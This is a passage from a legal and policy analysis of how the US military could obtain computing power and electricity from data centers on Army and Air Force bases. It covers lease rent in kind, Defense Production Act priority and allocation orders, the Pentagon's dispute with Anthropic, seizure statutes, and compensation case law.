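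Over a 50-year lease, how the Army's share is defined will matter more than its initial size. The Army is aiming for about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss at first and 3 gigawatts by 2029, according to The Texas Tribune. If each accelerator uses 2 kilowatts, a 2% share would grow from 1,000 accelerators to 30,000, while a fixed number would not grow. A claim on specific machines would be even worse for the Army, because they would be obsolete within a decade or so unless the tenant had to replace them.

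For wartime use, the Army would also want to save up its hours. At the higher land value, its rent would come to 84 million accelerator-hours a year, enough to run 50,000 accelerators for 70 days. Five years of saved hours would run them for almost a year. Section 2667 doesn't appear to forbid saving hours. The practical difficulty is that the cloud company would have to move paying customers off a tenth of the campus when the Army called in its hours, and it would want a say in how much notice it got.

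### Electricity when the grid fails

The military services have a stronger legal claim to electricity than to computing power. Item (D) of the in-kind list explicitly includes utility services and requires them to prioritize energy resilience during grid outages.

In its June 2026 request for power plants at seven bases, the Army made backup power a condition of the lease. Under the terms in the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* (2026), a plant normally sells its output to an outside buyer. If the grid is down for more than four hours, the plant must be able to supply the base directly, cut off from the wider grid. The base's critical operations must be able to continue for at least 14 days. The Army doesn't treat this backup power as the main form of rent, so the tenant owes other consideration. J News Network reported that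 in the November offer, the Army kept the 14 days but cut the time for restoring power to one hour.

The power arrangements at Fort Bliss and Dugway are less clear. The public notice for those sites doesn't mention backup power for the base. CRE Daily's *Data Center Development Accelerates on Army Bases* reported that Fort Bliss would have self-contained generation, but Army officials told El Paso's utility that the power source and the grid connection were still under review.

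The U.S. Air Force asks for less. If a developer at one of the first five bases builds a power plant, the Air Force requires a right of first refusal on its output, which it has explained as power during a grid outage. It would negotiate separately for any power it took. A right of first refusal usually lets its holder match another buyer's offer. Here the usual buyer is the data center next door, perhaps under the same ownership, and the notice doesn't specify whether the base could take power the data center was already using. A lease would need to specify that and fix a price in advance, because a base bargaining during a blackout would have little choice but to accept the developer's terms.

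Both claims depend on a grid failure, so a war that left the grid working would give the base no extra right to the plant's output. But an enemy might well attack the grid, and the base would then need electricity just when the government might also want the accelerators.

A full-sized plant with plenty of fuel could power both the base and most of the campus's accelerators. The Air Force's early plan for Davis-Monthan called for 30 to 40 megawatts to run the base off the grid for at least seven days. Forty megawatts is 4% of the output of a 1-gigawatt plant, so the example campus would have to switch off 20,000 accelerators but could keep 480,000 running. If a campus had built only its first 100 megawatts, the base would take 40% of the power.

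Fuel could force a much larger shutdown. An attack that brings down the grid may also interrupt gas deliveries, and Army officials told The Texas Tribune that gas turbines were the likeliest power source at Fort Bliss. Supplying a base for 14 days would take

40 MW × 24 hours × 14 days = 13,440 megawatt-hours

If the plant stored just enough fuel for that, running the data center at full power would burn it all in about 13 hours. To keep its promise to the base, the plant's owner would have to cut power to the accelerators almost immediately, including any that the Army was receiving as rent. Large gas turbines also can't run steadily at a few percent of their full output, so the plant would need smaller units to serve the base alone. A nuclear plant, which the Army's November offer allows, would avoid the fuel problem.

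At $100 a megawatt-hour, the electricity the base received during the 14-day shutdown would be worth about $1.3 million, while the computing the campus lost would have sold for $336 million. A developer facing that loss would want a limit on how much power the base could take, or compensation for a shutdown. Compensation above $500,000 a year could violate the cap on government payments.

The Army could protect part of its computing with a lease that gives emergency power first to the base's essential buildings, then to the Army's own accelerators, and then to commercial customers. If the Army had 9,600 accelerators, keeping them on would take another 19 megawatts and raise the fuel needed for 14 days by almost half. The developer would also have to design their cooling and network equipment from the start to run with the rest of the campus switched off.

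## Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Army would probably receive the use of a few thousand accelerators at most as rent from the example campus. If the government needed 50,000 quickly, it could place a priority order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 and be served ahead of other customers. It can do this regardless of who owns the land, so an order would bind the cloud company just as firmly at a data center in a Dallas business park.

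### Whether the Act is in force

The Act was in force at the start of December 2026, but only until December 11. Most of its provisions expire unless Congress renews them, and Congress has recently renewed them for months at a time instead of years.

The Act lapsed when Congress missed the September 30, 2025, deadline to renew it. A law passed that November revived it until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, the annual defense authorization act extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the updated version of that report (2026). The latest extension, in section 2004 of the stopgap spending law for fiscal 2027, moves the date from September 30 to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The President signed that law on September 2, and it took effect the same day, according to GovCon Wire's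 *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Federal funding runs out on the same day as the priority power. On November 30, Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had only a few working days left and would most likely pass another stopgap, lasting into February or March. An extension of the Act would probably go into the same bill, as it did in September. But the two are legally separate, so a stopgap without the extension would keep the government open while the priority power expired.

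Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses of the Act in the last 40 years. The earlier one ran from October 1990 to August 1991, spanning all of the fighting in the Gulf War. The government fell back on older laws, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act. An old text of the priorities regulation, TECO-Westinghouse's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, describes section 18 as a power to order "articles or materials" for the exclusive use of the armed forces. That clearly includes tank engines, but a cloud company could argue that it doesn't include computing time, which is a service. A lapse would therefore weaken a claim on a data center more than a claim on a factory.

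A bill to renew the Act for five years, H.R. 7688, is pending in the House. The Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but no companion bill had appeared in the Senate by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would let the President use the priority power only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The current Act requires no emergency, so the government could place an order in the weeks before a war. Under the bill, the President would have to declare an emergency first or rely on one of the dozens already in effect.

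The Trump administration has used the Act for energy in 2026. Its actions include presidential determinations on natural gas in April, up to $150 million for refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), and an October order to raise oil output (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

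### Priority and allocation

Section 101, in Title I of the Act, gives the President the two powers that matter for computing. Under the priority power, he can require a company to perform defense contracts before any others, and to accept such contracts if he finds it capable of performing them. Under the allocation power, he can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense requires, according to the U.S. Code.

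A priority order requires one supplier to serve one buyer first, and the supplier decides how to fit in its other customers. Under an allocation order, the government divides the supply itself. It could, for example, require every large cloud company to reserve a tenth of its accelerators for military work.

Both powers cover computing. Rented computing time is a service, and the Act defines services broadly enough to include any effort that a national defense program needs. Its definition of facilities includes buildings and the services that go with using them, which comes close to describing a data center. However, the priority power doesn't extend to contracts of employment, so an order that binds a cloud company can't stop its engineers from resigning.

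Under Section 101(b), the President must make two additional findings before controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the military can't otherwise meet its needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition on Title I in general, but the statute requires them only for control of general civilian distribution.

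An order for a tenth of one campus's capacity doesn't control the general distribution of anything, so it needs no such finding, but a rule dividing up the whole cloud industry's capacity probably would. The executive order that delegates the power treats the condition as covering related services too, though a government lawyer might argue that the condition mentions only "material" and that computing is a service. H.R. 7688 would also limit this kind of control to a year, plus up to 180 days if the President personally reported to Congress that the extension was essential (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

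The Commerce Department's regulation treats allocation as a backup for when priority orders can't meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. It provides for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet. A directive requires it to take or stop a particular action, and an allotment caps how much of something may go to a particular use. The set-aside looks the most useful for computing because it would let the government hold capacity before it knew exactly which jobs it wanted to run.

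Priority orders are routine. The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 a year, and most suppliers never notice them because they would have delivered on time anyway. Allocation is rare, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

### Who holds the power over computing

President Obama divided the section 101 powers among six departments in Executive Order 13603, signed in March 2012. Agriculture has authority over food, Energy over all forms of energy, Health and Human Services over health resources, Transportation over civil transportation, and Defense over water. Commerce has authority over everything else, including computing, because the order doesn't mention it.

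Commerce authorizes other departments, including Defense, to put ratings on their own contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6*, part of the government's general purchasing rules, calls these departments Delegate Agencies and defines a rated order as a contract, subcontract or purchase order in support of an approved program. For military programs, the Secretary of Defense must have determined in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.

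The word "program" leaves some room for argument. The purchasing rules define national defense as programs for military and energy production or construction, along with space, stockpiling, emergency preparedness and a few other activities. Running an AI model to plan air strikes isn't production or construction, so the government would have to rely on the broad last phrase in the main definition, "any directly related activity". A court would be unlikely to reject that argument during a war.

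The example campus would come under two departments' rules. The Army could place a rated order for accelerators under Commerce's regulation, but a rated order for the output of the developer's power plant would fall under the Energy Department's separate regulation. If the grid failed and the base and the accelerators both needed the plant, the two departments might have to agree on which to supply first.

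### From the order to the work

Under Commerce's regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 CFR part 700), a valid order has four parts: a priority rating, a delivery date ("as soon as possible" doesn't count), the signature of someone authorized to sign rated orders, and a statement certifying that the order is for national defense.

A priority rating begins with DO or DX, followed by a symbol for the program, such as A7 for electronic and communications equipment. Most military orders carry a DO rating. The Pentagon reserves DX for programs that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense has ranked as the most urgent.

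| Order | Goes ahead of | Time to accept or reject |
|---|---|---|
| DO | Unrated orders | 15 working days |
| DX | DO-rated and unrated orders | 10 working days |
| Either rating, for emergency preparedness | As above | As the order specifies, but at least 6 hours after a disaster or 12 hours before an imminent one |

The ordinary deadlines are slow for a war. A cloud company could take three weeks just to answer a DO order. The emergency deadline is much shorter, but it applies only to emergency preparedness, a term that comes from disaster law. An attack on the United States would probably qualify, but a war in the western Pacific that hadn't reached American territory might not.

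The company must accept unless it has one of the grounds for refusal in the regulation. It has to turn down a delivery date it can't meet, but it must then offer the earliest date it can. A full schedule of unrated work is no excuse. It may also refuse if:

- the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment";
- it doesn't supply the item or perform the service;
- it makes the item or performs the service only for its own use, and hasn't sold any for two years.

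The exception for own use could exempt some of the largest data centers from priority orders. If an AI lab owned all the accelerators on a campus and used them only for its own models, it could argue that it has never sold computing time. The lab sells answers from its models, which is a different service. The government could try an allocation order instead, since the allocation power covers facilities. Taking over the machines would require another law, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953.

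After accepting the order, the company must schedule its work to deliver on time. It has to displace other customers only if it can't otherwise meet the date. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order. If the cloud company needed replacement network switches, its order for them would go ahead of the switch maker's unrated orders. If the company and the military disagree about any of this, either can ask Commerce to step in, and a Commerce directive overrides the ordinary rules.

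A company can charge its normal price for a rated order, but it can't charge more or impose worse terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. Section 104 bars the government from using the Act to impose price controls without a joint resolution of Congress. The military also has to find the money in its budget. As of December 2026, the stopgap law in the Congressional Record forbids the Defense Department to start projects or activities that had no funding in fiscal 2026, so a computing program created for a sudden crisis might need its own appropriation before anyone could sign the order.

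Willfully disobeying a rated order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a cloud company, but executives would worry more about prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defies the court's order risks being held in contempt.

### What the displaced customers can claim

Section 707 protects a company from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act. The protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid, so a company that complies before a court has ruled runs little risk of owing damages to its other customers. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 707 doesn't expire with the rest of the Act, and neither does section 708, which allows voluntary agreements between companies and the government.

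Courts have broadly interpreted the Act's protection for companies that deliver late because they put government work first. In the 1960s, Douglas Aircraft and its successor, McDonnell Douglas, delivered about 90 jets late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because military work for the Vietnam War had taken up their suppliers' capacity. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court threw out the verdict. It held that the law could excuse delays caused by informal government requests for priority as well as by formal orders. A cloud company that delayed its customers' work after a phone call from the Pentagon could cite that case in its defense, although a written order would be safer.

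Section 707's protection doesn't include reimbursement. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military under the Act wanted the government to reimburse them for settling veterans' lawsuits. The Supreme Court refused because it read the section as a defense against claims, with no promise by the government to pay if the defense failed.

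The displaced customers probably can't recover from the government either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer had a valuable contract for steel plate when the government took the mill's entire output for the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. An AI lab that lost part of its computing time to a rated order would be in much the same position. It could stop paying for the hours it didn't receive but would have to absorb the cost of the delay.

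### An order for 50,000 accelerators

If the Army wants a tenth of the example campus for 90 days, it should send the order to the cloud company, because the developer could refuse an order for accelerators since it doesn't supply them. An order to the developer for 100 megawatts of hall space would be valid, but it would only give the Army room for its own machines.

The order would be for

50,000 accelerators × 24 hours × 90 days = 108 million accelerator-hours

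At $2 an hour, the price is $216 million. If the cloud company normally charges $3 an hour for a 90-day rental, it can charge the Army the same rate, for a total of $324 million. The $500,000 cap on lease payments doesn't apply because the order is a separate contract with a company that has no lease from the Army.

On the day the order arrives, the AI lab might be using 400,000 accelerators and smaller customers 80,000, with 20,000 free between rentals. The cloud company would give the Army the free machines and take the other 30,000 from paying customers. The regulation doesn't require it to spread the loss evenly. Taking all 30,000 from the smaller customers would cost them more than a third of their capacity. Taking them from the lab would cost it

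30,000 × 90 = 2.7 million accelerator-days

With 400,000 accelerators, the lab does that much work in just under a week. If its training run could continue on 7.5% fewer machines, it would finish about a week late, which would be inconvenient but manageable. Some training jobs can't easily run on fewer machines, and their delays could be longer.

The cloud company might gain overall. The Army would be paying for 20,000 accelerators that had been earning nothing, which at $2 an hour each adds $86.4 million of revenue over the 90 days. The company would lose some goodwill, and it might have to buy extra capacity elsewhere to keep the lab happy. There is no loss here comparable to the developer's $12 billion loss in the eviction example.

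A rated order from another agency could displace the Army from accelerators it receives as rent for its own land. If the Army was receiving 5,000 accelerators this way and the arrangement carried no rating, the cloud company could treat it as ordinary unrated work and fill the rated order first. The Army could avoid this by giving its share a rating, if it can make the share part of a qualifying contract.

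A data center's location on a base makes almost no difference to any of these steps. The Army could send the same company the same order for 50,000 accelerators in Virginia, or split the order among ten sites so that no customer lost much. It might prefer the base for physical security, but the Act gives it no stronger claim there. The order's legal reach also doesn't determine how soon the machines could run classified work, which depends on things like the network and the staff's clearances.

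### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The cloud company sells a fairly standard service and has little reason to object to a well-paid order, but an AI lab may object strongly to how the military wants to use its model. The government came close to testing the Act on this question in February 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

The Pentagon was already using Claude, including on classified networks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to allow all lawful uses. Officials threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply or to designate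 it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26 and called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. The Pentagon chose the designation. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company sued.

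In August a federal court in California ruled that one of the designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), though Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. Because the Pentagon never carried out its threat under the Defense Production Act, neither court had to decide whether the Act would have allowed it.

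The appeals ruling makes the threat harder to revive. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If the government later ordered an unwilling Anthropic to supply Claude, it would be relying in wartime on a supplier it had told the court could tamper with the product, and it would be giving that supplier a grievance.

### Supplying a model on the government's terms

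A rated order for access to a model that a lab already sells, on the lab's usual terms, should be valid for the same reasons as an order for accelerators. But the Pentagon wanted Claude without the usual restrictions on use, and Anthropic might be able to refuse such an order because a supplier can turn down a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment".

Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is such a term, because customers have to accept it before they can use Claude. Holding the military to the same rules as everyone else isn't discrimination, since the regulation forbids giving rated orders worse terms but doesn't require giving them better ones.

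The government would answer that "terms of sale or payment" means things like price, credit and delivery. If the phrase included limits on what the buyer may do with the product, a steel mill could escape the Act by putting "no military use" in its standard contract, and Congress can't have meant a defense law to work that way. It could add that the terms aren't fixed, because Anthropic had already adjusted its usage policy for some government customers.

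On the current wording, Anthropic's reading seems a little stronger. A software license is mostly a list of what the customer may and may not do, and it would be odd to leave it out of the terms of sale. But the ground for refusing an order comes from Commerce's regulation, which Commerce could rewrite, so a lab that relied on the regulation alone might lose that ground in a war. The Act itself requires only that the President find the company "capable" of performing. It also lets him allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, which a determined administration could read as permission to set the terms.

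Unrestricted access might still not give the military what it wanted. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests, and deleting a contract clause would not change that training. Claude could refuse an officer's request for a target list even if the officer had the legal right to make it.

### Changing the model

The lab would have to retrain the model to remove the refusals. Demanding this is the government's weakest case under the regulation, which lets a company refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Anthropic has never sold a version of Claude without its core restrictions, so it could argue that the Pentagon was ordering a new product.

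The government would reply that labs regularly adjust their models for customers. In June 2025, Anthropic announced a version of Claude for national security agencies and said the model refused less often when working with classified material. On this view, the company already customizes Claude for the military, and the Pentagon is only asking for more of the same. But the company chose those changes itself, and it had decided not to sell the disputed ones to anyone.

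Two earlier episodes somewhat support the government's position. The companies in *Hercules* made Agent Orange to the military's formula, under contracts that specified how to mark the drums. In March 2020, President Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. Neither episode settles the matter, because no company persisted in refusing. The chemical companies signed contracts. General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a smaller company when the order came, and soon signed a $489 million contract for 30,000.

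A lab would also raise the First Amendment. It could argue that deciding what a model will and won't write is an editorial choice, and that forcing the lab to train a model to produce text the lab objects to is compelled speech. Two Supreme Court decisions help the lab. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression, and in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado couldn't make a designer create wedding websites with messages she disagreed with.

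The government would compare the order to *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court let Congress require law schools to give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools remained free to criticize the military, and nobody would have mistaken the recruiters' words for theirs. Similarly, nobody reading a classified report written by Claude would take it for Anthropic's opinion. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it did, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI.

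The nearest precedent is a 2016 case in which the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would disable security features on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that writing code is speech and that the government couldn't force a company to make a tool it considered dangerous. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the court ruled on these objections. The order relied on the All Writs Act rather than the Defense Production Act, but a lab ordered to retrain its model would make much the same objections.

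The government's chances in court would therefore depend a lot on what it ordered. A court would very likely uphold an order for access to an existing model under the usual terms, and it might uphold one for access without limits on use, especially if Commerce amended the regulation first. An order to retrain the model would probably fail unless the lab had already sold something similar, though judges often defer to the military once fighting has started.

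Even if the government won, it might not get the model on time. The Act's exception for contracts of employment also applies to a lab, so the few people who know how to retrain its largest model could quit instead of doing the work. The lab would then have to tell the Army that it couldn't meet the delivery date.

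## Seizing a data center outright

If a company refuses a priority order, or the Army wants a whole campus under its own control, the government could try requisition, the compulsory taking or use of property with compensation. A cloud company still runs its own machines under a priority order, but after a requisition the government decides what runs on them, and a court may decide how much the government owes.

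### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the United Steelworkers called a strike that would have closed most of the country's steel mills. President Truman feared a shortage of steel for weapons and ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. Truman could have used the Taft-Hartley Act to send the workers back for 80 days, but Congress had passed that act over his veto and many people thought it anti-labor, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

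The companies sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Black's opinion held that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Being commander in chief didn't entitle Truman to take private property to stop a labor dispute from halting production. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted it hadn't met their conditions. Justice Douglas added that only Congress can authorize a seizure, because the government must pay for what it seizes and only Congress can raise the money.

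Courts have relied most on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential acts into three categories by what Congress had done about them. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events. A president has the least power when acting against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had provided other procedures that Truman didn't follow.

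Seizing the example campus without a statute would probably fall into the same category. Congress once gave presidents a general power to requisition property but let it expire. The government could argue that an expired law forbids nothing, so Congress has merely been silent. But Congress has kept several narrower seizure powers in force, which suggests that it chose their limits deliberately.

The law is different on a real battlefield. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), the Supreme Court accepted that an officer facing immediate danger may take private property, and that the government must then pay for it. A base commander under attack could probably commandeer the developer's power plant for a night, but a plan to run secret AI programs for six months wouldn't qualify.

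Even an unlawful seizure can last long enough to be useful. A district judge ruled against Truman after three weeks, but an appeals court suspended the order, and the government held the mills for 55 days. The example campus would supply 660 million accelerator-hours in that time. Still, the government needs a statute if it expects to defend a seizure in court. No president appears to have used any of the candidate statutes below to take computing power, so one can only predict how well they would fit a data center.

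### The general power that expired

Title II of the original Defense Production Act would have been well suited to seizing a data center. It let the President requisition equipment, or its use, along with the facilities needed to operate it. He first had to find that the need was immediate and that the government had exhausted all other means of getting the property on reasonable terms. Title II lapsed in 1953, and Congress formally repealed it in 2009 (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023).

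The government might argue that it doesn't need Title II, because the Act still lets the President allocate "facilities" on conditions he chooses. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes the allocation power as broad but "largely untested". The Act's history counts against reading that power to include seizure. Congress put allocation and requisition in separate titles in 1950, so it presumably didn't think that one included the other, and it later kept only allocation.

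Congress could restore the power during a war. Truman signed the original Act 75 days after North Korea invaded the South. The government could wait 75 days for a new requisition law in a long war, but in a month-long war over Taiwan it would have only the statutes already in force.

### Taking over a plant that refuses an order

Two statutes allow the government to seize a plant whose owner refuses a defense order. Neither has an expiry date, so both would remain in force if the Defense Production Act lapsed. During the lapse of 1990–91, President George H. W. Bush used Executive Order 12742 to delegate the power to place orders under both statutes, nine days before the air war against Iraq began.

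The broader of the two is 50 U.S.C. 3816, *Utilization of industry*, where section 18 of the Selective Service Act is now codified. It requires no war or emergency. The President must find that prompt delivery of "articles or materials" would serve national security, and Congress must have authorized buying them exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. If a company refuses the government's order, misses the deadline or won't deliver at the price set, the President may take "immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility" of the company and operate it to produce the goods.

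A data center is clearly a facility, but the cloud company could again object that computing time is a service, not an article or a material. The government's best answer might be to order a trained model, delivered as files on a storage drive, because that looks a little more like an article than machine time does. However, the statute allows seizure only of a facility belonging to the company that refused the order, and the AI lab that knows how to train the model doesn't own the accelerators. If the lab refused, the government could not seize the cloud company's machines. It would have to order the model from the cloud company, on the theory that the campus could readily be converted to making one.

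Size is another obstacle, because the government must notify the armed services committees of any order above $25 million and then wait for 60 days of continuous session of Congress. At $2 an accelerator-hour, $25 million covers all 500,000 accelerators for 25 hours. The statute also lets either house block a large order by resolution. That veto is almost certainly invalid since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), but the waiting period may well survive. Congress has never written a special rule for computing like the one for steel, which lets the Secretary of Defense demand a percentage of every producer's output and seize the plants of any that refuse.

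The other statute is 10 U.S.C. 4882 (formerly section 2538), reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*. It applies only when the country is at war or war is imminent, but it has no dollar limit or waiting period. It covers plants equipped to "manufacture" arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", and plants the government could readily convert to make them. To seize the example campus, the government would have to persuade a court that running a computation is manufacturing and that the results are supplies. Section 3816 is the better candidate because its term "other facility" isn't limited to factories.

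A similar law for the Navy, 50 U.S.C. 82, covers factories that make ships or "war material". But it lets the President take only part of a factory, which would be useful if the Army wanted a tenth of a data center campus.

Refusing an order under section 3816 or section 4882 is punishable by up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act. That threat may matter more to executives deciding whether to refuse than the government's doubtful power to seize.

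### Communications facilities

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the war powers in the Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 606, as "sweeping". Once the President proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, any department may use or control "any facility or station for wire communication". The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can end it sooner.

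The Act's definition of wire communication includes the equipment and services "incidental to" sending signals by wire or cable. The fiber lines, routers and switches at the example campus fit that definition. The government would argue that the accelerators do too, because remote customers use them only by exchanging messages with them. The cloud company would reply that the messages serve the computing, so the network is incidental to the accelerators. The company's reading is more natural. Congress added this power in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor, with telephone and telegraph systems in mind.

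The radio provisions don't authorize the government to seize a data center. They mention any device "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", which describes every computer chip, but the power to take over devices, as distinct from radio stations, covers only those suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. According to the U.S. Code's notes, the 1951 amendment concerned equipment an enemy could navigate by.

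Section 606 might be more useful for stopping work at a data center than for taking over that work. The President may close a wire facility and have its equipment removed. An order closing the campus's fiber links would cut off all remote customers within minutes, which closing the base's gate would not do. The Army could still work from inside the data halls if the staff cooperated.

### Condemning the land and buildings

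Condemnation is a court procedure in which the government takes real estate and pays for it. Under 10 U.S.C. 2663, *Land acquisition authorities*, a military department can condemn land for fortifications, coast defenses, training camps, munitions plants and the power supply for those plants. It can also take temporary use of the land instead of ownership. Data centers aren't on the list, but the statute would fit well if a mobilizing base needed the 1,400 acres to train new troops.

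Seizure is also fast. Ordinarily the Secretary has to negotiate with the owner, report to Congress and wait 21 days before starting the case. If the Secretary finds that this delay would harm national security, the Secretary can start the case first and report to Congress within seven days. In war, or when war is imminent, the government may occupy the land as soon as it files the petition.

Subsection (d), which lacks the list of purposes, lets a Secretary acquire any interest in land that is urgently needed for national defense and to maintain "the operational integrity of a military installation". It doesn't mention condemnation, but a general law, 40 U.S.C. 3113, lets agencies condemn real estate that they have authority to acquire. The Army could use subsection (d) to take the developer's power plant if the base would otherwise lose power. A court would be less likely to accept that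 a base needs 500,000 accelerators to operate.

The larger problem is that these laws cover land, buildings and fixtures, perhaps including the cooling system, but not the cloud company's accelerators. Invoking these laws would therefore leave the Army little better off than ending the lease.

Some power plants are covered by their own seizure laws. The Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency listed wartime powers over federally licensed hydroelectric projects and the Tennessee Valley Authority. Neither covers a gas plant, the kind most likely at Fort Bliss. If a campus ran on a reactor with a civilian license, section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act would apply. Once Congress has declared a war or national emergency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order the reactor to run, or send people in to run it, and must pay just compensation. That could be the clearest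 seizure power over any part of a data center campus, though it would give the government only electricity.

### Foreign interests and emergency economic powers

Presidents often rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in a crisis because its requirements are easy to meet. Once the President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, he can block, regulate or compel dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have "any interest".

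IEEPA doesn't cover an American cloud company's accelerators unless a foreigner has an interest in them. If a foreign investment fund owned 5% of the company, the government could argue that this is enough, but the Act is usually used to freeze property or forbid transactions, not to use the property for the Army. According to the U.S. Code, only one provision transfers ownership to the government. It applies when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and it covers only the property of foreigners who planned, aided or took part in the attack. IEEPA is therefore well suited to acting against a customer who is secretly working for an enemy, since the President could block the account and perhaps confiscate whatever the enemy had stored there.

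The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* makes a creative reading of any of these statutes riskier. The Court held in February 2026 that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports doesn't include the power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for a power of vast economic importance, and refused to exempt emergency statutes. Three more justices reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text. Taking over a large part of the cloud industry as "wire communication" would invite the objection that Congress hadn't clearly authorized it.

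The government would have better arguments for a wartime seizure than it had for tariffs. The Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, while the President has military powers of his own, and the Chief Justice acknowledged that Congress may intend to allow flexibility in national security. A court might give the government leeway to seize one campus during the fighting, but it would be harder to persuade if the government claimed the whole industry.

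### What the Constitution requires the government to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation". When the government takes property permanently, it usually owes the market value. The law on taking property temporarily comes mostly from the Second World War.

In June 1942 the government condemned a year's use of 93,000 square feet of a Chicago warehouse that General Motors rented for storing car parts. A court granted immediate possession, and the company cleared the space within 11 days. A jury awarded $38,597.86, based on the ordinary long-term rent for bare floor space. General Motors had offered to prove that moving cost it more than $46,000 and that it lost more than $31,000 in fixtures, while it still owed its own landlord about $40,000.

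In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that measure as too low. The government owed what a temporary occupier would have paid the tenant in an open market, including the extra a tenant would have charged for having to move out. It also owed compensation for damaged fixtures, but not for lost business. A footnote left open whether the government can condemn a service, "such as the furnishing of heat and light". The same question applies to computing time, so the government would have a stronger legal case if it took possession of the machines.

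Of these cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) most resembles the seizure of a data center. In November 1942 the Army took over a family laundry in Omaha, kept most of its 180 employees and one of the owners as manager, and washed soldiers' clothes there for more than three years. The laundry had no other plant, so it stopped serving its regular customers and lost many of them. A jury set the rent at $70,000 a year and added $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear. The Court approved the rent and held that the government also had to pay for the temporary use of the customer base, if it had any value a buyer would pay for. The ruling came more than six years after the Army moved in.

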